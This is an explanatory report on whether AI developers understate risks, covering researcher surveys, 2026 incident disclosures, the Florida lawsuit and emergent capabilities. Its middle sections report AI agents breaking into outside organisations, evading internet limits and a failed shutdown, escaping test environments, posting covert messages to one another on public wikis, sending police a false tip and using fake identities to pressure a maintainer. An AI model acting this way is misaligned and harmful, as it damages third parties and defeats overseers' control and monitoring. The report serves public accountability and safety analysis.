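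Neither extreme is plausible. If the true share were as low as 25%, only 2,000 of the 9,000 researchers who didn't respond, or about 22%, would hold a view that half of the respondents hold. Worried researchers would have to have been much more likely than others to answer the survey.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the link is weak. She is writing about the 2023 survey, which had a 15% response rate, but says the others were very similar. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts paid people to take part, which attracts some who don't care about the subject. About 95% of those who answered a first question finished the survey, so few can have quit because they objected to the questions about extinction.

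Her best evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of machines smarter than humans also had a median of 5%. People who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey to raise the alarm about it.

Grace found some bias, but in both directions. Women replied at about two-thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People with a first degree from Asia also replied less often than average, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment.

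This evidence is a good answer to the charge that worried researchers were overrepresented in the sample, but it is a much weaker defence of the 5% figure itself. If people who have hardly thought about the question give the same median as everyone else, the figure may not rest on much expertise. Grace herself raises the possibility that some respondents say 5% when they mean "almost certainly not".

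### What the critics object to

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* gives his reasons. Some questions required respondents to assume that somebody will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task, which not all researchers accept. He also doubted that most respondents analyze the questions carefully before giving a percentage.

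Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He complained that it invited "baseless speculation about human extinction" without describing how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objected that the choice of conferences left out the leading ones on AI ethics. She had ignored her own invitation and suspected that busy senior people generally do the same, which would make the sample more junior.

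Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts has received funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and treats AI as a leading threat to humanity. Grace replies that funding for this kind of work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money also goes to paying respondents, to encourage a more representative group to answer. These points address the suspicion that somebody slanted the results, but funders can still influence the field, because an organisation that worries about extinction is more likely to fund a survey about it.

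Dietterich's point about assumptions is strong where it applies, but AI Impacts also asked about extinction without further conditions and got similar answers. His doubt that the answers rest on careful analysis is harder to answer, and Grace largely accepts it. In AI Impacts' FAQ, she says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and defends the survey on more modest grounds. People used to say that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and the public might have relied on that for reassurance. The survey shows that this claim is false, even if the individual guesses are poor.

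### Asking what worries people most

O'Donovan and colleagues, of University College London, object to treating researchers as forecasters. They think asking for probabilities hides the uncertainty and variety in a field, so in mid-2024 they asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They received 3,718 answers.

Karanam explains in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that she read the answers herself and that the categories involved subjective judgment. The team sorted the answers into 51 categories, assigning each answer to as many as three. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk was at 3.4%, below hype about AI at 5.1%.

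The 3% depends on how the team defined its categories. It counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk. An answer saying that humans would lose control of AI might therefore be in one of those categories instead, although AI Impacts counts permanent disempowerment together with extinction. If no answer is in more than one of the three categories, they add up to 8.4%, which is still a small minority but well over twice the headline figure.

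The form of the question matters even more. In October 2026 Cybernews, a technology news site, asked 103 researchers to choose the greatest risk of the next ten years from a list. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 20.4% chose misalignment, 37.9% chose misuse by people, and 28.2% chose structural effects such as concentrated power. Misalignment was a far more common answer here than in the London team's open question. The surveys were two years apart and had different respondents, which may explain part of the gap, but a short list also shows people options they wouldn't have thought to write down.

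The London respondents were generally optimistic. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87% thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks, and only 9% thought the risks were greater. In an earlier official survey, 57% of the British public thought the benefits at least balanced the risks.

Grace, of AI Impacts, criticizes the London survey because it had a 4% response rate, reported no efforts to measure bias, and excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. The London team kept only questionnaires from people who had ticked a consent box, which may explain the exclusions. But the criticism of the response rate is fair, and the earlier arithmetic applies equally to a reassuring result. About 3.7% of the people invited answered the open question, so the share of all invited researchers who worry most about extinction could in theory be anywhere from almost zero to 96%.

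Severin Field took a third approach in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asking 111 experts whether they agreed with a series of statements. He found that 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since someone can think that newspapers exaggerate a danger and still want researchers to work on it.

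Field attributes much scepticism to the unfamiliarity with safety research that he found among the least concerned experts, but the link is weak. Calling the risks overstated had a correlation of only −0.23 with knowing the term "instrumental convergence", the technical name for Hinton's point that control helps with nearly any goal. Squaring that figure shows that familiarity with the idea accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in people's answers, so most of the disagreement must have other sources. When Field gave his respondents short texts about the danger, their opinions barely changed.

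### Slowing down

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier models. This was probably the Cybernews poll, in which 39.2% wanted to slow down and 15.7% wanted a temporary pause, a total of 54.9%. Another 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. "Stopping" is too strong a word for a temporary pause.

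Even a random sample of 103 people has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the true figure could easily be below half. Cybernews also ran its survey in the first days of October, three weeks after Amodei had called for a slower pace and Altman had agreed with him. That position was more fashionable by then than it had been in 2024. In an earlier survey of researchers, which Tech Brew (2025) covered, four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% supported it. Wanting to go slower than now is a stronger view than opposing the fastest possible development, so researchers may have become more cautious, but the two questions are too different to prove it.

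People can want AI development to slow down and still be optimistic about AI. According to Playtech, 48.5% of the Cybernews respondents expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and 29.1% expected it to be bad. Yet 63.7% thought it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Many apparently expect AI to turn out well but think it is moving too fast for them to be sure.

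The public holds similar views. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, 55% of Americans said slowing AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Any inside knowledge that the developers' staff have is therefore not needed to explain a preference for caution.

### Do researchers in industry answer differently?

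As far as anyone has measured, people in industry don't sound more worried than academics in anonymous surveys, as they might if companies were concealing a danger that their staff could see. Karanam reports that the share naming existential risk was about the same in industry and academia. In the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, both groups gave a median of at least 5% for extinction or disempowerment.

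In Field's survey, industry respondents were slightly less worried than academics. Their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 3.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 1.57 for AI safety researchers. But only about 18 respondents worked in industry, so the 0.3 difference between them and academics could well be chance. The safety researchers clearly differed from both groups, though there were only about ten of them, and most came from a fellowship for people who want to work on AI safety.

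These comparisons would reveal a fear common across the whole industry, but they are nearly useless for detecting one inside OpenAI or Anthropic. "Industry" includes engineers who predict supermarket sales and know no more about unreleased frontier models than professors do. Even the London survey had fewer than 1,000 respondents from industry and the public sector together, so its industry figure for existential risk probably comes from about 30 answers or fewer. None of these teams has reported separate results for the staff of frontier developers, who are the people the argument is about.

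Company leaders and academics differ more clearly on how soon very powerful AI will arrive. Fortune (2025) contrasted the forecasts of Altman and Amodei with an AAAI survey, in which more than three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AI with human-level general ability. AI has advanced a great deal since then, in early 2025. By October 2026, 22.3% of the Cybernews respondents thought such AI already existed, although about half still thought that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. An executive who expects superintelligence in three years will sound more alarmed about this decade than an academic who expects it in 50, even if they agree on how dangerous it would be.

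The leaders who have publicly given numbers don't seem less worried than researchers in general. The low end of Amodei's 10–25% range equals the median answer in the latest AI Impacts survey, although his figure covers a wider set of disasters. Hubinger's estimate is also above that median, even though it covers only extinction within the next ten years. If these two are understating their concerns in public, their private estimates must be well above the typical researcher's.

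## Have developers held back facts about incidents, harms and unreleased models?

Surveys measure opinions, but companies can also hold back facts, such as the news that their AI has broken into someone's computers. In 2026 several developers admitted to such incidents, sometimes months afterwards. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists most of those that became public between July and October. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs an Australian case from government emails, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) gives the date of an earlier incident on a German website.

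| What happened | When | When the developer knew | When others learned of it | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models broke into three organisations during tests | From April | Late July | Public: 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google's Gemini broke into three companies during tests | May | Not stated | Public: 18 September | Google, after a Wall Street Journal inquiry |
| OpenAI agents used outside wikis as message boards | From 24 May | Apparently by 21 June | Public: 4 September | Outside researchers |
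| An OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | Agency: 10 September. Public: 24 September | OpenAI told the agency; the prime minister told the public |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | July | 20 July | Public: mid-July (the break-in), 21 July (whose agents) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| An Anthropic model sent police a false tip | 18 July | Not stated | Public: 9 October | Anthropic |
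| An Anthropic model used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer | Summer | Not stated | Public: 23 October | Anthropic |
| A Meta model broke into a company during a test | Not stated | Not stated | Public: 5 August | Meta |
| An OpenAI model in training got round limits on its internet access | 20 September | The same day | Public: 25 September | OpenAI |

A company may disclose an incident late because it didn't know about it, was still investigating, or knew enough to speak but kept quiet. A single delay can involve more than one of these reasons.

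### Ignorance, investigation or concealment?

The Medicare case is the most fully documented. An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It retrieved both public and non-public files, though the government says it reached no personal information. OpenAI took 84 days to notify the agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*. OpenAI apparently didn't know about the incident for up to 55 of those days. Its security team found it while reviewing billions of past runs and had documented it by 12 August, 29 days before the company notified the agency.

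Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had first "wanted to understand more of the facts", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He accepted that the company should have spoken much sooner. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that he apologised and said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately.

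It is fair to call those 29 days investigation time, but that does not justify waiting so long. The agency's staff needed only about four days after noticing OpenAI's email to confirm the weakness and take the portal offline. By then, the portal had stayed online for 34 days after OpenAI documented the break-in, and somebody else could have used the same weakness. Deliberate concealment seems unlikely, because OpenAI reported the breach and Kwon agreed that it might otherwise never have come to light. However, OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, six days after outside researchers had exposed the wiki episode, so embarrassment may have prompted it to report sooner than it otherwise would have.

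The government was partly responsible for the last two weeks of the delay in informing the public. Nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard about the breach, and the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing "without mutual agreement".

The wiki episode is the strongest case of a developer not disclosing an incident. OpenAI's agents made about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers, where they shared answers to their tasks. A moderator began deleting the posts in June. Visitors from OpenAI's own network browsed the site on 21 June, and the posts stopped the next day. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers who later reconstructed the pages inferred that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down. The visits don't show that anyone senior knew, but somebody probably acted on what they saw. OpenAI acknowledged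 the episode only after the researchers published their report 75 days later.

OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment as a research question, to be reported in documents such as system cards. It had followed the usual procedures for a security incident after the Hugging Face break-in, but it saw the wiki posts as another example of behaviour it had already described in its research. This explanation may be sincere, and it makes a deliberate plan to deceive less likely. But a moderator can't learn from a general description in a system card why thousands of strange posts are appearing on his site. If OpenAI knew in June what its agents were doing to other people's websites, its silence was closer to concealment than to not knowing or still investigating.

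OpenAI's silence may also have delayed discoveries elsewhere. Anthropic audited its own cybersecurity tests only after OpenAI had announced the Hugging Face break-in. It checked 141,006 runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. Neither Anthropic nor the affected organisations had noticed them. BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic published its findings nine days after OpenAI's announcement.

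Ignorance is the best explanation for Anthropic's delay. If each incident was a single run, a random check of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 2% chance of finding any of them. But Anthropic could have avoided this ignorance by checking whether supposedly isolated tests could reach the internet, which is much easier than reading 141,006 records. In *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report that Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said many specialists would see the lapse as "sloppy". Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, told them that Anthropic found the hacks "because they started looking for them". If OpenAI had publicised the wiki episode in June, other developers might have started looking a month earlier.

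OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in, the most serious incident of the year, much faster. Hugging Face had already announced that an AI agent had probably got into its systems, but it didn't know whose. The day after OpenAI found out that the agents were its own, it said so publicly. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) describes how, by the end of July, OpenAI had found that the incident affected more outside organisations than it had first reported. The first account was probably incomplete because the investigation took time.

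OpenAI limited outside scrutiny. It brought in two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, but it set the terms of their review. According to Fortune, they covered roughly the week of the break-in and did not examine a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI's technical report disclosed that the models had been leaving one another messages since May, but the outside reviewers were not in a position to check most of that longer history.

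Google's delay looks more like deliberate silence than any other except OpenAI's over the wiki, though the evidence is thinner. The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google all happened in tests run by the same startup, Irregular. Meta disclosed its incident six days after Anthropic did, and Irregular said both came from the same problem in its test environment. OpenAI mentioned related incidents at other developers in a statement about its own incident at Irregular. By early August, any customer of Irregular had a good reason to check its records. Google confirmed its May incident 44 days after Meta's disclosure, and only when a newspaper asked.

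Google may have told the three companies privately, or Irregular may have been slow to tell Google. The Associated Press does not report when Google found out or why it waited. Without that date, nobody can establish that Google concealed the information, but each week that passed after Meta's announcement makes it less plausible that Google did not know.

Anthropic's October disclosures are harder to judge because the dates when it noticed the incidents are missing. It published both disclosures itself, and one came out of an internal review, so it is reasonable to guess that the company did not know about the incidents at first and later investigated. The false tip did little damage because it was marked as spam and never reached the police.

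By September OpenAI was disclosing incidents much faster. When a model got around its internet limits on 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, but an automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI published these embarrassing details within five days. In *What Also Happened*, the blogger thezvi complains that the company buried them in a Friday announcement. Fewer people read a disclosure made on a Friday, but that is a much smaller fault than staying silent for 75 days.

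### Tens of thousands of incidents

On 26 September, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which frontier models had done something an outside evaluator would consider problematic. Her unnamed sources said many had not become public. Some had happened in the real world and others in internal tests.

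The number is weaker evidence of an enormous cover-up than it sounds, because it includes failed attempts and tests in which the companies were trying to make their models misbehave. The sources also said that most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm. Developers run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even rare misbehaviour can produce many incidents. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one experiment, where it could not complete the task any other way. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts. Someone who knew the number of runs could have worked out the total from the percentage Anthropic had published.

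The total also depends on what counts as one incident. The activity on the German wiki could be a single incident or 17,000.

The number of outsiders affected is a better guide to whether companies have told the people who need to know. OpenAI said in September that it had notified dozens of third parties, and the figure had passed 100 organisations by the time it appeared in Sydney on 6 October. It was still searching about 50 petabytes of records, spending more than $500,000 a day, to review agents' activity since November 2025. So some affected organisations probably hadn't been told because OpenAI hadn't found their cases yet.

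thezvi accuses OpenAI of "slow walking" its disclosures, though he accepts that the number of incidents is part of the reason. He also gives the company credit for pausing its work after incidents and strengthening its oversight. One of his complaints is that it lets affected organisations decide whether to go public, and publishes only anonymous summaries in the meantime. This policy is defensible, since publicity about a weakness can attract more attackers, and the Australian agency wanted a say over any announcement. It is also convenient for OpenAI, because few organisations want to advertise that somebody broke into their computers.

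### What OpenAI told the users of ChatGPT

OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that its agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on public image-hosting sites. These users had not opted out of letting the company train its models on their data.

Florida made a much broader accusation on 1 June 2026, when its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that they sold ChatGPT to the public as safe while knowing it was dangerous. It opens with OpenAI's statement that the product was "built with safety in mind", to which the state replies "Not so", as LBC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over AI safety* describes. The suit has ten counts, including negligence and strict liability, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

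The state alleges that OpenAI assured parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers, and advertised it for managing health, farms and family businesses without saying that it can be wrong. According to the complaint, the free version does not check a user's age, and parents receive alerts only in "limited situations" and only if they have linked their account to their child's. The state also claims that OpenAI designed the chatbot to agree with people and keep them talking, because long conversations supply training data and sell subscriptions.

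The alleged consequences include deaths. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide after long conversations in which, the complaint alleges, ChatGPT encouraged him. The complaint also alleges that the accused gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University used ChatGPT to prepare. No court had ruled on these allegations when the state filed its suit.

OpenAI did not immediately respond when asked about the lawsuit, according to Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). It had already answered some of the same claims in November 2025, in a case brought by Raine's family. It told the court that ChatGPT had not caused Raine's death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use. ChatGPT's screen also carries a notice that it can make mistakes, which helps OpenAI against the charge that users had no warning but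 doesn't answer the complaint about what the advertisements left out.

The complaint is weaker evidence of concealment than its language implies. The state claims personal knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements, and pleads everything else "upon information and belief". The state's evidence of harm comes largely from published studies, newspapers and other people's lawsuits, which the public could already read. To show that OpenAI hid a danger, the state needs evidence of what the company knew and when.

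The most relevant allegation in LBC's summary is that OpenAI's own documents had contained warnings since at least 2023 that the model could coach people on committing crimes, and that Altman overruled safety staff. The allegation is much more serious if those documents were internal. If they were public ones, such as system cards, OpenAI did warn specialists, while its customers saw mostly the advertising.

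The state also cites Altman's 2015 blog post about extinction to show that he knew AI could be deadly. It does show that, but he published the post himself, so it can't show that he hid the danger.

A verdict might not settle whether OpenAI concealed anything, because advertising can mislead customers even when the company believes it. *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (Perry, 2026) reports that Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction on 28 September, arguing that OpenAI had admitted it could not regulate its own technology. The request relies partly on the year's break-ins, some of which happened without OpenAI's knowledge, according to *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026). OpenAI may have been negligent in those cases, but it can't have been concealing the break-ins before it learned of them.

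### What directors and court records have revealed

OpenAI's directors could ask to see safety records that the public could not, but at least one says Altman misinformed them. The board dismissed him in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it, and he returned within days. Helen Toner, a director who voted to remove him, said on a podcast in May 2024 that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that Altman had told directors a safety board shared with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4, but when Toner asked for proof, she found it had approved only one.

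Bret Taylor, who became OpenAI's chair after the dismissal, responded to Toner's interview by citing a law firm's review, which concluded that the board did not remove Altman over concerns about product safety or security. That finding is compatible with her account of the safety processes, because the directors could have received wrong information about safety and still dismissed him over a wider loss of trust. If her account is right, the board was not the check on OpenAI's public statements about its safety reviews that outsiders assumed it was.

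More records came out in Musk v. OpenAI, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accuses the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. OpenAI calls the suit an attempt to harm a competitor. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified in 2025 about a 52-page memo in which he had accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever also said most of his material came from one colleague, Mira Murati, and that he had not checked it with others involved, so the memo is closer to one person's account than to the findings of an investigation.

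The Florida complaint quotes private notes, from the same case, in which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, considered turning the nonprofit into a business. "Making the money for us sounds great and all," he wrote. Brockman had to read entries from his diary to the jury in May 2026. The notes support the claim that OpenAI's leaders had financial ambitions that its public promises didn't mention, but the lines that Florida quotes don't show that Brockman thought AI was more dangerous than he said in public.

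The complaint also repeats an unnamed board member's remark to the New Yorker that Altman is "unconstrained by truth". The remark is an opinion about his character and doesn't identify any test result or safety review that he misreported. Toner's claim is more useful for judging whether OpenAI withheld facts about risk, because the safety board's records could confirm or refute it. But it concerns models from 2022 and 2023, so it shows little about how the company reviews models today.

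### Models that outsiders never see

Outsiders know least about models in internal deployment, which means that a company uses them itself but has not released them. When a developer releases a model, it normally publishes a system card, customers start reporting faults, and independent researchers can run their own tests. Until then, outsiders depend almost entirely on what the company chooses to tell them. After the wiki episode, OpenAI described a policy of reporting misalignment in documents like system cards. That policy works badly for a research model that never goes on sale, because such a model may never get a system card.

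The public sometimes learns about an unreleased model because something goes wrong. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that "a highly capable, internal-only research model" was the main driver of that break-in. The agent that got into the Medicare portal was also internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. So a customer who tested ChatGPT thoroughly would have learned little about the systems causing the most trouble.

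Many researchers expect this gap to grow. In interviews in August and September 2025, Field and colleagues asked what companies would do with models that can meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected companies to release them, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government. Seventeen of 25 held the looser expectation that companies or governments will increasingly reserve advanced systems for their own use.

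The most common reason given for holding a model back, raised in 12 interviews, was that selling it would help competitors catch up. Ten participants mentioned limited computing power, since a chip that is serving customers can't run the company's own experiments. One former employee of a frontier developer suggested that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. If so, a company would earn more by using the model than by renting it out, unless customers would pay ten times the cost of running it. Six participants thought companies would hold models back for security, a reason the public might agree with.

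Commercial pressure also discourages secrecy. Ten participants said that companies need revenue and investment, and a startup founder thought that secrecy is less likely than people assume, because "holding a model back is expensive". One doctoral student expected companies to get round this by keeping their best models private and selling weaker ones trained to imitate them. Customers' experience of the weaker models would then be a poor guide to what the companies' best models could do.

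These are predictions from a small sample, and the team used Claude to sort the answers into categories, so the exact split means little. The reasons are more informative, because most of them have nothing to do with hiding danger. Even when a company keeps a model to itself for ordinary commercial reasons, outsiders can't check what it says about the risks. A participant from a nonprofit called internal-only use "a big risk factor" because "there's just less information". If the unnamed sources in Axios's November report are right that the newest internal models are hard to contain, outsiders lack the information that matters most.

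The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, did not get access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to a Financial Times report cited in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The government said the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic. Anthropic's claim to have "always been transparent" is largely true of its general warnings about AI, but those warnings don't let anyone check a particular model before the public starts using it.

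## How do unexpected capabilities and limited understanding affect what developers can truthfully say?

A developer could publish all its files and still understate a model's dangers, because nobody has a complete list of what the model can do. Anthropic took about three months to find out that its models had broken into other organisations, even though the evidence was already in its own records. An ability that no test has brought out leaves no record to check. People in the field use the term "capability surprise" for a model ability that its developers didn't predict, or didn't find until late in training or after release.

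### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

During basic training, developers track a model's loss, the same quantity as the log-perplexity in Jakub Pachocki's proposal. The loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add computing power, training text and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Engineers can fit this curve to small models and predict the loss of a much larger one fairly accurately.

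Developers can't use the scaling curve to predict what a larger model will be able to do, as *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) pointed out. Its best example is OpenAI's GPT-3, which came in several sizes. No version with fewer than 6 billion parameters could add three-digit numbers correctly even 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters was correct 8% of the time, and the one with 175 billion was correct 80% of the time.

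A model's average loss can fall smoothly despite a jump like this because each skill accounts for very little of the text. Suppose the answers to sums make up one token in 100,000, and a model goes from guessing among ten digits to always being right. Its loss on those tokens falls by about 2.3, but its average loss falls by only 0.000023. On Pachocki's measure, GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 by about 0.08, which is more than 3,000 times as much.

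Ganguli and colleagues think companies are more willing to invest because general performance improves predictably as models get bigger. A company can therefore promise investors a better model with some confidence, but may be unable to tell the public which dangerous skills that model will have.

A language model can still surprise its developers after training, because people can type anything into it. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, adapted GPT-3 for role-playing, and players found that with the right inputs they could make it discuss any subject. Ganguli and colleagues concluded that even once a model is finished, "creators and users may not be aware of most of its (possibly harmful) capabilities".

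All of them, including Dario Amodei, worked at Anthropic. They wrote this more than a year before the company released Claude, and Anthropic later told investors in its prospectus that it may discover some capabilities late. The company has therefore acknowledged its ignorance in general terms, but that is easy to forget when it says something specific and reassuring about a new model.

### Do abilities really appear suddenly?

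Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They argued that nobody could predict such an ability just by extrapolating from smaller models' results. If that is true of arithmetic, it could also be true of designing weapons, in which case developers could not tell from testing a safe model that the next larger one would be dangerous.

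*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributes most of the sudden jumps in models' abilities to how researchers score tests. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model earns a point only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability p, and the digits don't affect one another, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the score rises from 3% to 33% to 77%, so gradual improvement looks like a sudden jump on a graph.

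"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored. When the researchers gave GPT-3 models partial credit for answers close to the correct one, performance improved smoothly with size. They also generated more test questions, because a test with 100 questions can't reliably detect a success rate of one in 1,000. With more questions, small models that had seemed unable to do arithmetic did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, two all-or-nothing scoring methods accounted for over 92% of the jumps that others had reported. The researchers also used all-or-nothing scoring to produce a jump in image models, where nobody had reported one.

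Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* covers this work under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable", a stronger claim than the experiments support. Many harms are all-or-nothing too. If a cyberattack has ten steps and a model has an 80% chance of completing each one, the attack succeeds about 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. The attack fails if any step fails, so the sudden rise in successful attacks is real even if the underlying skill grew smoothly. Schaeffer's argument implies that a developer could still foresee the danger by scoring each step, if it had thought to test that kind of attack.

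Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation and thought it incomplete, and some later work supports them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that on two multiple-choice exams, one of them MMLU, which covers dozens of subjects, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain threshold. Their scores then rose sharply. The same threshold appeared with smoother scoring.

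Schaeffer himself later helped explain why smooth scoring doesn't always work. A multiple-choice score depends on how likely the model finds the right answer compared with the wrong ones, and both can change as models grow. For example, a larger model might raise the probability of the right answer from 10% to 20% but that of a wrong one from 8% to 25%, and so get a question wrong that the smaller model got right. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured this effect on a science exam in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). The raw likelihood of the right answer was closely correlated with the computing power used in training for about 90% of the questions, but this fell to 40% when they measured that likelihood relative to the wrong answers.

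Chance also affects whether a skill seems to appear suddenly as models grow. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of copies of small models that differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training examples. On an addition task, the copies tended to split into those that had learned the skill and those that had not, even when the team used a continuous score. The share that had learned it rose gradually with model size. A researcher who trains only one model of each size may therefore see either a sudden jump or a gradual improvement, depending on chance.

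The study's largest models had only 1.5 billion parameters, because training a big model hundreds of times would cost far too much. Developers face the same cost. If a frontier model lacks some ability after a single training run, its developer can't tell whether all models of that size would lack it or this one lacks it by chance. A second run with the same recipe might produce a more dangerous model.

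Two studies of how often prediction works seem to disagree. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back over 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance was noisy, showed no trend, leapt suddenly, or even got worse as models improved. But Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, all then working at Apple, fitted a simple formula to 12 popular tests:

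−log Q = A / C^α

Here Q is accuracy, C is the computing power used in training, and A and α are constants for each test. They fitted the equation to smaller models and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing power. Their predictions were off by only about two percentage points on average.

The Apple team used a consistent recipe, which makes prediction easier. It also excluded from the fit any model that scored less than five points above guessing, because those results were too erratic. The formula can therefore predict how an ability will grow once it has appeared, but it is much less useful for predicting when models will gain the abilities they lack, which are usually the ones that matter for safety.

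Developers might get earlier warning of new capabilities by measuring how well a model predicts a solution it can't yet write. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, gave models worked solutions from stronger models and recorded how highly they ranked each next token. A model that fails a problem may still assign high probability to the crucial steps once it has seen the beginning of the solution. The team used these records to rank 18 models on hard reasoning tests, and their ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the true one, where 1 is a perfect match. Ranking the same models by their loss on ordinary web text gave a correlation of only 0.36.

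The second figure is a reason for caution about Pachocki's plan to set limits using perplexity, but it doesn't refute it. He compares one company's models on computer code, while Patel and colleagues compared models from six families on general text. Their method is also limited, because somebody has to think of the dangerous task and supply a solution.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), from October, still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests testing any claimed jump by changing the scoring, separating easy questions from hard ones, changing the prompt, and looking for a mechanism inside the model. For someone reading a developer's safety claims, the outcome of this dispute matters less than whether the developer was tracking the relevant skill before it became dangerous.

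### How wrong have forecasts been?

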